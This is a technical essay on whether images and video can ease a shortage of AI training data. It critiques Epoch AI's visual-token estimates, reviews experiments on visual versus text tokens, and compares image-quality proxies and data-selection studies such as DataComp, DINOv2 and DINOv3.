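In June Villalobos and colleagues concluded that images and video would not prevent a shortage, even though their table had more than three times as many visual tokens as text tokens. Text datasets were growing about 2.4-fold a year, so the combined stock, 4.2 times the text alone, would delay the date when developers ran out by only about a year and a half. Their stated assumptions imply 4,050 trillion tokens for video, which would make the combined stock about 9.5 times the text and the delay about two and a half years.

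By August the visual total had fallen by almost three-quarters, mainly because Epoch AI no longer used YouTube's share of traffic to scale up the amount of video. But the conclusion became more favorable because Epoch AI now asked how large a training run could be in 2030. Under the scaling rule it used, compute grows with the square of the data, so three times the data allows about nine times the compute, which it rounded to ten.

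Their central figures, however, add 440 trillion visual tokens to 500 trillion of text, which gives 1.9 times as much data, not three, and allows 3.5 times the compute. Tripling the data would take 50 tokens for each image and each second of video. The report gives the visual total as "roughly 400T" and then suggests that images and video might each contribute as much as text. The authors may have counted the 400 trillion once for images and again for video.

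To use the whole tripled stock, developers would also have to train on a larger share of visual data. Two-thirds of that stock would be visual, while images made up 10% to 40% of the training data in the models Epoch AI looked at.

The third assessment is in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned. *AI in 2030* says that multimodal data (images, video and audio) might increase the public stock "10x or more" with existing ways of cutting such data into tokens. It gives no calculation, but the August figures show roughly what rate this would require. A tenfold increase on 500 trillion tokens of text means adding 4,500 trillion, or 225 tokens for each of the 20 trillion images and seconds of video. This is about ten times the August rate and close to the 255 and 256 tokens that GPT-4o and the Meta model take in. Most likely, the estimate changed because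 Epoch AI stopped using the compressed rate and started counting the tokens that models process.

That choice makes the stock look larger without adding any images. Epoch AI acknowledged that the equivalence with text is unclear, and that it holds only if training on visual data improves valuable abilities as much as the token count implies.

### Whether image tokens can replace text tokens

Experiments from 2026 tested part of that condition. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of images or video. If video tokens taught language as well as text tokens do, the model with added video should have predicted text much better, as if its text had doubled. It did slightly better than the text-only model on ordinary web text. On a separate collection of notes, which differed more from the training text, every mixture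 did slightly worse than text alone. Models trained on captioned images were the worst at predicting text, and the researchers suspected this was because captions are written in a different style from ordinary text.

In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of images from that of captions. They trained pairs of models at six sizes. Both models in a pair read the same text, including the text beside images, but one received the images and the other blank tokens in their place. On text without images, the two models' prediction errors never differed by more than 0.13%, and the average difference was almost zero. Their average scores on 15 language tests were also close.

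The pictures did help with the text beside them. On that text, the model with blanks had an error 3.4% higher than its partner's at the smallest training budget and 8.1% higher at the largest, which was about 24 times as big. This matches OpenAI's 2020 finding that larger models gain more from a picture. A single rate for all models, such as 22 or 30 tokens per picture, cannot reflect that difference.

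Wu and colleagues also found a narrow benefit on text-only questions. The largest model trained on real images was better at following directions and tracking where objects were from written descriptions, but its gains in geometry and physical common sense were less consistent. These models had at most 3 billion active parameters, and visual data made up less than a quarter of their training tokens, so larger models trained on more images could behave differently.

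Adding visual training to a finished language model can damage its language skills. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) reports that, for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, training on video before the usual fine-tuning on captioned images raised scores on image tests by an average of 5.1 points. The model still lost 18.6 points on a test of school mathematics after the fine-tuning, but it lost more without the video stage. The fine-tuning data contained no text-only examples, which other developers mix in to limit such losses.

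Adding text to visual training data has a clearer benefit. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) kept the visual data fixed at 50 billion tokens and added between 12.5 billion and 200 billion tokens of text. More text improved both image understanding and image generation, with the largest relative gains in reading charts and answering questions that need outside knowledge. Text can therefore partly make up for a shortage of images, but there is little sign so far that the reverse is true.

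For general language ability, then, the best-supported conversion rate is close to zero tokens per image, well below the 22 or 30 in Epoch AI's calculations. A forecast for image models can avoid the conversion by counting both the stock and the training sets in images, as Villalobos and colleagues did in 2022. That removes the 512-fold spread in the rates, but a thumbnail again counts as much as a museum scan.

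## What makes an image good training data

Villalobos and colleagues had only crude measures of image quality, such as resolution, when they left it out of their 2022 forecast. For text, they counted a work as high quality if it had passed a human filter, meaning that an editor had accepted it, reviewers had checked it, or volunteers had corrected and kept it. They could therefore estimate the amount of high-quality text by adding up books, news articles, scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and similar sources.

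### Human filters for photographs

Stock libraries, which license pictures to publishers, reject blurred or badly lit submissions. Photo contests collect votes, and social platforms count likes. Some developers rely on these human choices. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which presents a dataset for the last stage of training text-to-image models, describes "high-quality" as an ambiguous label for real photographs and reports that automatic scores could behave unpredictably on professional work. The project started with platforms where people had already made aesthetic judgments and ended up with 168,424 real images, about one for every 60,000 that Google DeepMind used for SigLIP 2.

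Pictures that editors choose or many people like may still be of little use to a model. Textbook editors check for accuracy and clarity, which also make text useful for training a language model. Picture editors look for photographs that will sell, but a model that has to spot pedestrians from a moving car learns little from another well-lit office scene, even a popular one. Likes are a worse guide, because they depend on how many followers the photographer has.

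Contest votes have their own distortions. Members of the website DPChallenge vote on how good a photograph is for a set theme, such as skyscapes. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* reports that the researchers who collected these votes found lower scores for themes with unpleasant associations, such as fear, and more disagreement about unconventional pictures.

The human filter has also become less important for text. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) cited a dataset of 5 trillion tokens that software had filtered from ordinary web pages. Models trained on it did better than models trained on collections that people had chosen.

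### Quality as the result of a training run

The 2024 paper therefore used another working definition, which its authors called fairly vague. Under this definition, one dataset is higher quality than another of similar size if training on it leads to better performance. The definition also works for images, but it has some awkward consequences.

One is that quality belongs to sets of images. Let P(S) be the test score of a model trained on a set S. The value of a picture x is then

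v(x, S) = P(S with x added) − P(S)

If S contains no brain scans, adding one might raise the score slightly, but adding an identical copy would then do almost nothing. If the developer had added the copy first, the copy might have raised the score and the original would have done almost nothing. The two files have the same pixels, so no one could determine the value of either by inspecting it alone.

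Nobody can measure v for one picture in a billion either, because its effect is smaller than the chance variation between two training runs, so researchers compare whole training sets instead. *DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) set up a competition to do this. Participants choose a training set from a pool of up to 12.8 billion image-text pairs, train a CLIP model of fixed design on it, and test the model on 38 tasks. One run takes between 4 and 40,000 GPU hours, depending on the size of the pool. Small runs are only a rough guide to large ones. The rank correlation between results at different scales was between 0.71 and 0.90, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely.

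The result also depends on the test. ImageNet scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the average score across the 38 tasks, but a negative correlation with scores on some individual tasks. A training set that is better on average can therefore be worse for a particular task.

Gadre and colleagues also objected to comparing sets of equal size, because developers choose how many images to keep and are really limited by their pool of images and computing time. The competition fixes both limits and lets participants choose the size of their set. If one participant keeps 6.4 billion pairs and another keeps 3.2 billion, the first model is trained on each pair twice and the second on each pair four times. This design is more useful for a forecast because it shows how much of the pool is worth using, while comparing equal-sized sets only shows which one has better images.

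### Five test pictures

Training runs are too expensive to repeat for every choice, so developers rely on quality proxies. These are scores that a program can compute cheaply for each picture in place of its unknown value in training. Five invented pictures help to show where each proxy fails:

- a night photograph from a moving car, 12 megapixels in size, with smeared headlights and only a filename for text
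- a bar chart of unemployment by region on a white background, with alt-text that repeats its title
- a stock photograph of two people in suits shaking hands in an office, which thousands of websites use with an accurate caption
- a brain scan from a medical article, 512 pixels wide, with the caption "Fig. 3b"
- a polished AI-generated portrait of a woman in evening light, posted with the request that produced it

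### Resolution and sharpness

Resolution is the easiest proxy for quality to compute. The pipeline in *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026), for example, discards images with fewer than 65,536 pixels, the number in a square 256 pixels wide. But large images can still be blurred, distorted or damaged by compression. *4KLSDB* (2026) found these flaws in some of the about 390,000 images that met its 4K size requirement, and dropped the fifth of the images that scored lowest for technical quality and visual appeal.

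A common test for blur compares each pixel's brightness with that of its neighbors. Along a row, the program adds the brightness of the two neighbors and subtracts twice the pixel's own. At a sharp edge, where brightness runs 0, 0, 100, 100, this gives 100 and −100. If blur spreads the edge to 0, 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100, 100, it gives 20, then zeros, then −20. The variance of these values over the whole picture (the variance of the Laplacian) is therefore high for sharp pictures and low for blurred ones. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* combines this variance with BRISQUE, a score based on how far a picture's local contrast differs from what is normal in undistorted photographs.

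The night photograph would normally score low, but dark photographs also contain grain, which varies from pixel to pixel as fine detail does, so a grainy one can score as sharp. The test doesn't distinguish deliberate blur from accidental blur. The human raters for *JoyAI-Image* (2026) also confused intentional blur with defects and overrated dark, artistic photographs, so they needed extra training.

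Developers often add checks on brightness and variety. The filters in *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) remove pictures that are very bright or very dark, have unnaturally strong colors, or have low entropy. Entropy measures how varied the shades in a picture are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels that have shade i. With 256 shades of gray, H can be anything from 0 to 8. If the bar chart is 90% white and its other pixels are spread evenly over 32 shades, H is about 1. If the brain scan is 60% black and the rest is spread over 128 shades, H is about 3.8.

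*MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model for making posters and infographics, tested a filter that required an entropy of at least 4 and an average brightness below 0.9. If the filter measured entropy in this way, it would reject both the chart and the scan. It kept 43% of 1.18 billion images. A model trained on those images scored 0.12 on a test of drawing legible text, compared with 0.52 for a model trained on the unfiltered set. The filter also had limits on size, shape and watermarks, so the lower score may have several causes, but the removal of charts and other pictures with plain backgrounds is a likely one. The developers dropped the filter and instead described flaws such as watermarks and blurry faces in the captions.

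A blurred picture can also be useful for part of the training. Diffusion models learn to remove noise that ranges from slight to so heavy that only the rough layout is visible, and under heavy noise a blurred picture looks the same as a sharp one. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (Daras, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) therefore used blurred pictures only at the heavy noise levels. In a test where 90% of the pictures were strongly blurred, this method gave an FID of about 6.2 (lower is better), compared with 8.8 from training on the sharp 10% alone and 45.3 from treating all the pictures alike. When the blur was slight, treating them all alike gave 2.5, so the blurred pictures helped without any special handling. A model could learn how streets are laid out from the night photograph, but not what a headlight looks like.

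### Predicted aesthetic rating

An aesthetic predictor is a model that estimates how much people would like a picture. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which helped select training images for the first versions of Stable Diffusion, feeds a picture's CLIP embedding into a small network that outputs a score from 1 to 10. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* traced the ratings used to train it. They cover 255,530 contest photographs from DPChallenge with about 200 votes each, 146,372 AI-generated pictures with 1.2 ratings each on average, and 26,730 pictures rated by 18 volunteers. Fifty people supplied 87% of the ratings for the AI-generated pictures.

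The audit then ran the predictor on 249,351 images of works in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a common cutoff for "high quality". In a second collection, none of 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6, while 208 of 214 Paris street scenes by the painter Edouard Cortès reached 6.5. Realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits scored highest, and half of a small sample of low-scoring pictures showed inanimate objects. The portrait of the woman in evening light would therefore score high, and the chart and the scan would score low.

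Other predictors give high scores to different kinds of images. Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) compared predictors' scores with ratings of 1,000 pictures by people with backgrounds in art, design and photography. The LAION predictor's rank correlation with those ratings was 0.29. Two newer predictors, which tended to score black-and-white photographs highly, reached 0.43 and 0.45, and Baidu's own reached 0.74. Baidu's predictor had an advantage because its training ratings probably came from the same procedure as the test ratings. The report also found that results became inconsistent when several people ranked the same pool of pictures together, which suggests that people don't share a single taste that a predictor could learn.

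### Match between picture and caption

The usual measure is the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image and its text. LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28. Gadre and colleagues kept the 30% of their pool with the highest scores.

This is the only one of the six proxies that always needs text. On the home pages of the million most popular websites, 22% of images have no alt-text, and 11% of the rest have only a word like "blank", according to figures cited in *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024). If a captioning model writes the missing text, the score measures how well that model agrees with CLIP, which may have little to do with the image's value as training data.

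Text printed in an image can raise its CLIP score when the caption repeats it, even if the caption describes little else in the picture. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) found text in 55% of the images in LAION-2B, and many captions repeated some of it. Images with text had an average CLIP score of 0.336. Painting over the text lowered the average to 0.297, while painting over random areas lowered it only to 0.326. Removing the text therefore erased about two-thirds of their average margin above the 0.28 threshold. The bar chart would pass easily because its alt-text repeats its title, even if CLIP had learned nothing about unemployment.

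*The Devil is in the Details* (2023) proposes mirroring a picture before CLIP scores how well it matches its caption, so that words in the picture affect the score less. CLIP reads mirrored words badly but still recognizes a mirrored dog. Generic captions cause a different problem, since "a nice photo" fits almost anything. The scoring method in *TuringViT* (2026) therefore measures how much better a caption fits its own picture than it fits other pictures.

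The CLIP score also depends on what CLIP learned to recognize. Hong and colleagues found that a CLIP filter kept pictures from stock-photo sites and from American and British news sites far more often than average. It removed pictures related to non-Western countries, older women and LGBTQ+ people more often than others. They criticized earlier work for treating quality as a property of the data itself, even though the filters had been chosen for their effect on particular tests, such as ImageNet. The handshake would pass because its caption is accurate, but the night photograph would fail because its caption is only a filename, and the scan would fail too.

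### Similarity to a trusted set

Developers can also choose images that resemble a collection they already trust. For one of their filters, Gadre and colleagues grouped the CLIP embeddings of their pool into 100,000 clusters, found the cluster nearest to each ImageNet training image, and kept only the images in those clusters. The method needs no captions, although CLIP itself learned from captioned images.

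The result depends on the trusted set. ImageNet has categories for suits and desks, so the handshake image would probably be kept, but it has none for bar charts or brain scans. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a search of about 2 billion web images that started from more than 20 collections, two of them made up of street scenes. That search would be more likely to keep the night photograph. It found about 134 million images, and adding the starting collections brought the training set to 161 million.

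*Sapiens2* (2026), which presents models that analyze pictures of people, reduced about 4 billion images to 1 billion, keeping only those in which at least one person measured 384 pixels or more on the shorter side. That rule excludes even a perfect photograph of a mountain. The weakness of filtering with a trusted set is that it finds more of what the set's owner already knew to look for. The MOSS-Image developers included a medical collection with 13.6 million usable records in their training data rather than relying on a filter to find enough scans on the web.

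### Position among clusters

Clusters can also show how common a kind of picture is in a pool. A program groups pictures with similar embeddings, then takes a smaller share of the large clusters than of the small ones. Suppose a pool has 900 product photographs and 100 brain scans, and the developer wants 200 pictures. Drawing equally from both clusters takes all the scans and one in nine of the product photographs. If the pool had 900 scans and 100 product photographs, each scan would have a one-in-nine chance of being chosen, even though the scans themselves were no different.

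*IronViT* (2026) started with 85.5 million pictures. Basic filtering and a check for near-duplicates left 79 million, pruning within clusters left 64 million, and balanced sampling left 40 million. About 86% of the discarded pictures had passed the quality filter and were removed because of what else was in the pool. The handshake would probably be discarded for the same reason, as would the portrait, since the web is full of attractive faces, but the brain scan would be kept.

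This proxy works only as well as the network that produces the embeddings. If the network has seen few medical pictures, it may put every kind of scan into one cluster and fail to distinguish those that show a rare tumor. Damaged files can also form small clusters, and balanced sampling then gives them extra weight. Baidu's researchers tried to avoid this by sorting pictures into 10,000 categories and giving more weight to categories with high average aesthetic scores, but this brings back the bias against charts and scans.

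### Difficulty for a trained model

A trained model learns little from an image it already handles perfectly. For a labeled image, difficulty is easy to measure as the model's error, which is −ln p when the model gives the correct label a probability p. The error is 0.05 when p is 95% and 3.0 when p is 5%. An unlabeled image has no correct answer to compare against, so researchers use substitutes such as the distance from the image's embedding to the center of the nearest cluster, or the model's error when it fills in hidden patches of the image.

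For text, Villalobos and colleagues cite a study that scored web pages by how well a language model could predict them and got the best results after removing about half. For images, Gadre and colleagues cite Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who showed that removing some images from ImageNet can make a model's error fall faster than the usual scaling law predicts. That work did not cover image-text training or larger datasets.

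A high difficulty score can mean that a picture contains something the model hasn't learned yet, or that it contains nothing to learn. The brain scan is hard for a network trained on holiday photographs because scans are new to it. Parts of the night photograph are hard because blur has destroyed detail that training can't recover. In the extreme case, a picture of random static gets a very high difficulty score when a model has to predict its hidden patches, but teaches the model almost nothing about the world.

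### How the proxies disagree

The table applies all six proxies to the five pictures. The entries are reasoned guesses for illustration, not measurements. The sharpness row includes the brightness and entropy checks. In the clusters row, "high" means that the picture is rare and a program would tend to keep it.

| Proxy | Night photo | Chart | Stock photo | Brain scan | AI portrait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
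| Resolution and sharpness | Low | Low | High | Middling | High |
| Predicted aesthetic rating | Low | Low | Middling | Low | High |
| Match with caption | Low | High | High | Low | High |
| Similarity to ImageNet | Low | Low | High | Low | Middling |
| Position among clusters | High | Middling | Low | High | Low |
| Difficulty for a trained model | High | High | Low | High | Low |

Each of the five pictures scores high on at least two of the six proxies and low on at least two, so a developer who required a high score on every proxy would discard them all, while one who required a high score on any single proxy would keep them all. The AI portrait scores high on the proxies that favor clean, attractive pictures, and none of the six takes a picture's origin into account. The MOSS-Image developers used a separate detector to remove generated pictures.

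The proxies also only rank images, while a forecast of the usable stock needs a cutoff. Methods for setting one vary widely. *4KLSDB* set its cutoff by looking at samples and kept 80% of its pictures. *Sapiens2* checked its limits with small human audits and kept about 25%, mostly because it was collecting pictures of people. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* used a search that returned about 7% of its pool. Of the cutoffs described here, only the top 30% by CLIP score in *DATACOMP* came from training models on different shares of a pool and comparing the results, so it is the closest to a measurement of how much of a pool is worth using. It applies to captioned web pictures and CLIP models, and nobody has a comparable figure for the trillions of photographs without captions.

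## Experiments that compare selected and unselected images

To test a way of selecting images, researchers train the same model twice with the same amount of computing, once on the selected images and once on the whole pool or a random part of it. Apart from chance, any difference in the test scores comes from the images. The model trained on selected images has usually scored higher, even when nine-tenths of the pool was discarded, but the gain was large on some tests and close to zero or negative on others.

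These experiments fix the amount of computing, as the DataComp competition does, so they compare training on a large set of mixed quality with training repeatedly on a smaller, better set.

### Filters for 12.8 billion image-text pairs

Gadre and colleagues built the DataComp pool from Common Crawl's archives for 2014 to 2022, which held about 88 billion distinct pairs of image links and text. They tried to download about 40 billion of the images and obtained 16.8 billion. They then removed about 19% of the pairs as sexual or otherwise unsafe, and another 3% because the image was nearly identical to one in a test set. They drew 12.8 billion pairs at random from the remaining 13.1 billion.

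They ran more than 300 experiments with simple filters. Some filtered by language, caption length and image size. Others selected images with ImageNet category names in the caption, images that resembled ImageNet photographs, or images with a high CLIP score. The table shows scores, in percent, for the full pool. The retrieval column averages three tests, mostly of matching pictures with sentences.

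| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| LAION's rule (English text, CLIP score of at least 0.28) | 1.3 billion | 75.5 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4 | 58.8 | 65.0 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score and similar to ImageNet | 1.4 billion | 79.2 | 60.8 | 66.3 |

The best filter kept 11% of the pool and raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.3% to 79.2%, cutting the error by a quarter. A larger CLIP model trained on LAION's two billion pairs had reached 78.5% with nine times the computing. The average score over all 38 tests rose less, by 4.2 points, and LAION's rule did better than this filter on retrieval.

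When Gadre and colleagues picked pairs at random, smaller sets always gave worse models, though only slightly worse until the set became very small. When they selected pairs by CLIP score, keeping about 30% gave better models than keeping more or fewer.

The benefit also changed with the size of the pool. Each version of the competition has a tenth of the pairs and a tenth of the training of the next larger one. The combined filter raised the ImageNet score by 12 points with 128 million pairs, 17 points with 1.28 billion and 7 points with 12.8 billion. With only 12.8 million pairs, it scored 3.9%, below the 5.1% from the CLIP score alone, because it left the model with 1.4 million different pairs. These results are a poor basis for predicting what a filter would do with trillions of images, because they cover only four pool sizes and the pattern is uneven.

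### Networks that choose the training data

In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) at Apple and the University of Washington used a range of CLIP models to filter DataComp's pool of 128 million image-text pairs, then trained a new model on each selection. A filter's ImageNet accuracy did not predict how good the new model would be. One filter was 30% less accurate on ImageNet than OpenAI's CLIP models but chose equally good training data. Developers therefore can't count on each better model to select better data for the next.

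The quality of the filter's own training data mattered more. Fang and colleagues started with 10 million image-caption pairs from Conceptual 12M, a relatively clean web collection, and replaced more and more of them with unfiltered web pairs. The filters' own ImageNet accuracy fell steadily as the unfiltered share grew, but their usefulness for selecting data dropped after only a small amount was added, and from then on their selections were only slightly better than no filtering. A plausible reason is that a filter trained on mismatched captions learns to accept them.

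The researchers trained their best filter on 357 million pairs whose captions people had verified, then briefly on ImageNet and two collections of carefully captioned photographs. They used it to select the top 15% of the 12.8 billion pairs, about 1.9 billion. A model trained on that set reached 81.4% on ImageNet, compared with 79.2% for the best set from DataComp, but the average over the 38 tests rose only from 66.3% to 66.9%.

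The extra stage explains much of the uneven gain. In a comparison using a smaller model, data from a filter without that stage gave 72.9% on ImageNet and an average of 61.2%. Adding the stage raised the ImageNet score to 76.2% but slightly lowered the average, to 60.9%, because the filter had learned to find pictures that help with ImageNet.

When Fang and colleagues added the 357 million verified pairs to the 1.9 billion selected ones, the ImageNet score did not improve, going from 81.4% to 81.3%. The verified pairs were more useful for training the filter than for training the model itself, at least for a model of this size and a fixed amount of training.

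Other filters used only the image. One was trained to distinguish ImageNet photographs from ordinary web images, and a model trained on its selection from the 128 million pairs scored 26.6% on ImageNet, compared with 17.6% without filtering. A similar filter that used Conceptual 12M images as its good examples led to a score of 21.8%. Filtering with a CLIP model trained on the same Conceptual 12M examples, which also used the captions, raised the score to 28.9%.

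Some of the benefit of filtering image-caption pairs comes from removing captions that do not fit their pictures. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives a mathematical proof that filtering helps when web pairs contain such mismatches. A picture without a caption has no mismatch to remove, so filtering can only help by changing which pictures the model trains on.

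### Newer filters and missing images

The best ImageNet score on the 128-million-pair pool has kept rising. It is 17.6% without filtering, 29.7% with DataComp's best simple filter, and 37.1% with the filter of Fang and colleagues. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) reached 40.1%, more than double the unfiltered score, with the same model and number of training steps. This is the strongest evidence that the choice of web pairs matters, but it comes from a small model with little training, and the gains at the full scale of the competition were much smaller.

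Comparisons across years have become less exact because DataComp distributes links to images, and many of the links no longer work. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that 22.3% of the 128 million links were dead in June 2024. For the smallest pool, of 12.8 million images, *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) reports downloading 11.49 million, and *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) reports recovering only 8.77 million. A filter tested on a download missing a third of its images has fewer to choose from than one tested in 2023, so small differences between published scores mean little unless the researchers reran the older filters on their own copy.

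Selection has also helped other models that train on captioned pictures. *Alchemist* (2025) trains a small model to rate pictures by how useful they are for training a text-to-image model. Training on the selected half of a dataset gave results comparable to training on all of it. On two further collections, of 2 million and 6 million image-caption pairs, selected pictures beat the same number of random ones at both 20% and 50% of the collection. These collections were much smaller than a web pool, and at least some of the data had already been through an earlier selection.

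*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, compared curated and uncurated data for training models that answer questions about pictures. It started from 10 million examples and kept the model, the training recipe and the amount of computing fixed. The curated data produced better models at all three sizes, from 1 billion to 4 billion parameters. The study tested the company's whole curation process at once, so it doesn't measure how much choosing the pictures contributes.

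### Images without text: DINOv2

The best-known early comparison for self-supervised training is in *DINOv2*. Meta's researchers collected images from web pages and removed unsafe links and duplicates, which left 1.2 billion images. They then searched this pool for pictures that resembled those in a set of seed collections. The seed collections included ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-22k with about 14 million images, a collection of landmark photographs, and several datasets for telling similar things apart.

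The search used embeddings from a network trained on ImageNet-22k without labels. For large seed collections, the program took the four web images most similar to each seed image. For small ones, it sampled web images from the cluster nearest to each seed image. The seeds and selected images totaled 142 million. Removing near-duplicates and searching the pool took less than two days on 160 graphics processors.

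To test the result, the researchers drew 142 million images at random from the same source. They trained one model on the selected images and another on the random ones, for the same number of steps, and a third on ImageNet-22k alone. The scores are percentages, except in the last row, which shows how well the model's outlines of objects overlap with the true ones.

| Test | Random web images (142 million) | Selected images (142 million) | ImageNet-22k (14 million) |
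|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.3 | 85.8 | 85.9 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool older models) | 59.4 | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| iNaturalist 2018 (plant and animal species) | 68.0 | 82.3 | 81.1 |
| Finding photographs of the same Oxford landmark | 54.3 | 64.6 | 62.5 |
| Places205 (types of scene) | 67.2 | 67.6 | 67.0 |
| ADE20K (outlining objects in a scene) | 48.5 | 47.7 | 46.6 |

Training on the selected images raised scores by 10 to 14 points over random images on tests of species, landmarks and difficult photographs, and by 2.5 points on ImageNet. The two sets gave almost equal scores on classifying scenes, and the random images gave higher scores on outlining objects.

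The large gains came on tests similar to the seed collections. The seeds included pictures of landmarks, which resemble those in the Oxford test. iNaturalist, a species test, was not among the seeds, and the researchers took the gain there as proof that scale and diversity help in new areas. But one of the seeds, ImageNet-22k, has many categories of animals and plants. A model trained on it alone scored 81.1% on iNaturalist, only 1.2 points below the model trained on ten times as many selected images. Most of the advantage over random images on that test was therefore available from the seeds themselves.

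The last column may be the most relevant to a forecast of the image supply. Training on the 142 million selected images gave better results than training on the 14 million in ImageNet-22k on every test but one, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. That is a modest gain from ten times the data, in a run shorter than the final one. The researchers also found that the larger set helped more as the model grew.

### From 17 billion Instagram pictures to 1.7 billion: DINOv3

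Two years later, Siméoni and colleagues worked with a pool of roughly 17 billion public Instagram images, about 14 times as large. They combined retrieval from seeds with clustering, because retrieval finds pictures that are useful for known tasks and clustering covers the rest of the pool.

They computed a DINOv2 embedding of each image and sorted the images into 200 million small clusters. They grouped those into 8 million larger clusters, then 800,000, then 100,000 and finally 25,000. A sampling program divided the target number of images among the 25,000 top-level clusters as evenly as their sizes allowed, then repeated the division at each level down to single images. It chose 1.689 billion images, about a tenth of the pool. The small clusters held 85 images on average, of which the program kept about eight, but it took a smaller share from crowded clusters.

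For the retrieval step, they searched the same pool for pictures that resembled those in seed datasets, much as the DINOv2 researchers had done. Finally, they added public collections unchanged, including ImageNet and a set of street photographs. One training batch in ten contained only ImageNet pictures.

They then trained a model for 200,000 steps on each kind of data:

| Training images | ImageNet, nearest neighbor | ImageNet, simple classifier | ObjectNet | iNaturalist 2021 | Paris landmarks |
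|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 80.1 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Clustering only | 79.4 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieval only | 84.0 | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Combined | 84.6 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

The combined set scored highest on all five tests. It beat the raw pool by 23 points on Paris landmarks and by 2.4 points on ImageNet with a simple classifier. Retrieval did better than clustering on ImageNet and species but worse on landmarks and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions. Clustering did slightly worse than no selection on the nearest-neighbor test, which gives a photograph the category of the labeled photographs most similar to it, as measured by the model.

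Some of the combined set's lead on ImageNet comes from training on ImageNet's own images. The full run had a million steps of 4,096 images, and each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images was used about 320 times, compared with about twice for each image in the clustered set.

The comparison was also short. At 4,096 images a step, 200,000 steps used 820 million images, less than half of the clustered set and about 5% of the raw pool, so no model had to repeat a raw image. The experiment shows that the model learned more per image from the selected mixture. It can't show whether the 15 billion discarded images would have become useful in a run long enough to use up the good ones.

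### Larger and smaller gains in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent case for lighter selection also comes from Meta. In *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) argued that the DINO models rely too heavily on images chosen to resemble the tests, which may make a model less reliable on unfamiliar images. They trained their own model, Pixio, to fill in hidden parts of images, using 2 billion images from the web.

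They found that product photographs and pictures full of text dominated the raw images. They changed how often each picture came up instead of cutting the pool to a fixed size. First, they measured how badly a model trained on the raw images reconstructed each one. The sampling program then accepted each picture with a probability equal to its error, so a picture with an error of 0.3 was accepted three times in ten, and easy pictures, such as a shoe on a white background, came up less often. They also removed pictures with little variety of color, which were mostly text.

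Researchers trained models on several image sources, showing each model about 5 billion images, counting repeats. The depth test measures the error when a model estimates distances in indoor photographs, so lower scores are better.

| Training images | ImageNet, nearest neighbor | Depth error | ADE20K | Pascal (outlining objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1.3 million) | 77.2 | 0.395 | 42.9 | 77.1 |
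| 2 billion web images, raw | 54.2 | 0.351 | 44.7 | 78.0 |
| 2 billion web images, after light selection | 59.5 | 0.321 | 46.8 | 80.2 |

Light selection improved all four scores and, unlike the seed-based selection in DINOv2, also helped with outlining objects. Training on ImageNet's 1.3 million images still gave by far the best score on the ImageNet test and the worst on the other three. The 2 billion web images would look like poor data if judged only by the ImageNet score.

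The finished Pixio model was smaller than the DINOv3 model it was compared with, but had a lower depth error on indoor scenes (0.268 against 0.320). It did worse than both DINOv2 and DINOv3 in a test on driving scenes. Yang and colleagues had expected this, because DINOv2's training data included over a million street photographs and they had added none to Pixio's.

Another recent paper, *IronViT*, found smaller effects. It trained the same model for 100,000 steps on the images from each stage of its selection process. Removing 6.5 million damaged, poor or near-duplicate images from the original 85.5 million barely changed the results. The ADE20K score rose from 52.1 to 52.2, and accuracy on a newer set of ImageNet-style photographs fell from 77.4% to 77.3%. Pruning similar images and balancing the clusters left 40 million, less than half of the original set. Training on these raised the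 scores to 53.5 and 78.1%, a gain of only about one point on each.

The training method may have hidden some of the effect of selecting images. The model learned by copying the outputs of several networks that had already trained on far larger collections. Those outputs contain a good deal of information about any image, so the choice of images probably matters less than when a model learns from the pixels alone.

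*MajorTOM:Elliot Pretrain* (2026) found mixed results when it compared training on a quarter of a satellite image collection, chosen by clustering, with training on a random quarter. The model trained on the selected quarter scored 3.1 points higher on a test of spotting debris and oil at sea, 0.1 to 0.7 points higher on three other tests, the same on four, and 2.0 points lower on a test of mapping crops. The runs had only about 6.4% of the steps in the model's official training, so the researchers called for a longer comparison.

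Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) adapted the search to video, using seed collections to select clips from a large YouTube pool. Training on the selected clips raised the average score on tests of visual understanding by 1.4 points over training on the unselected pool.

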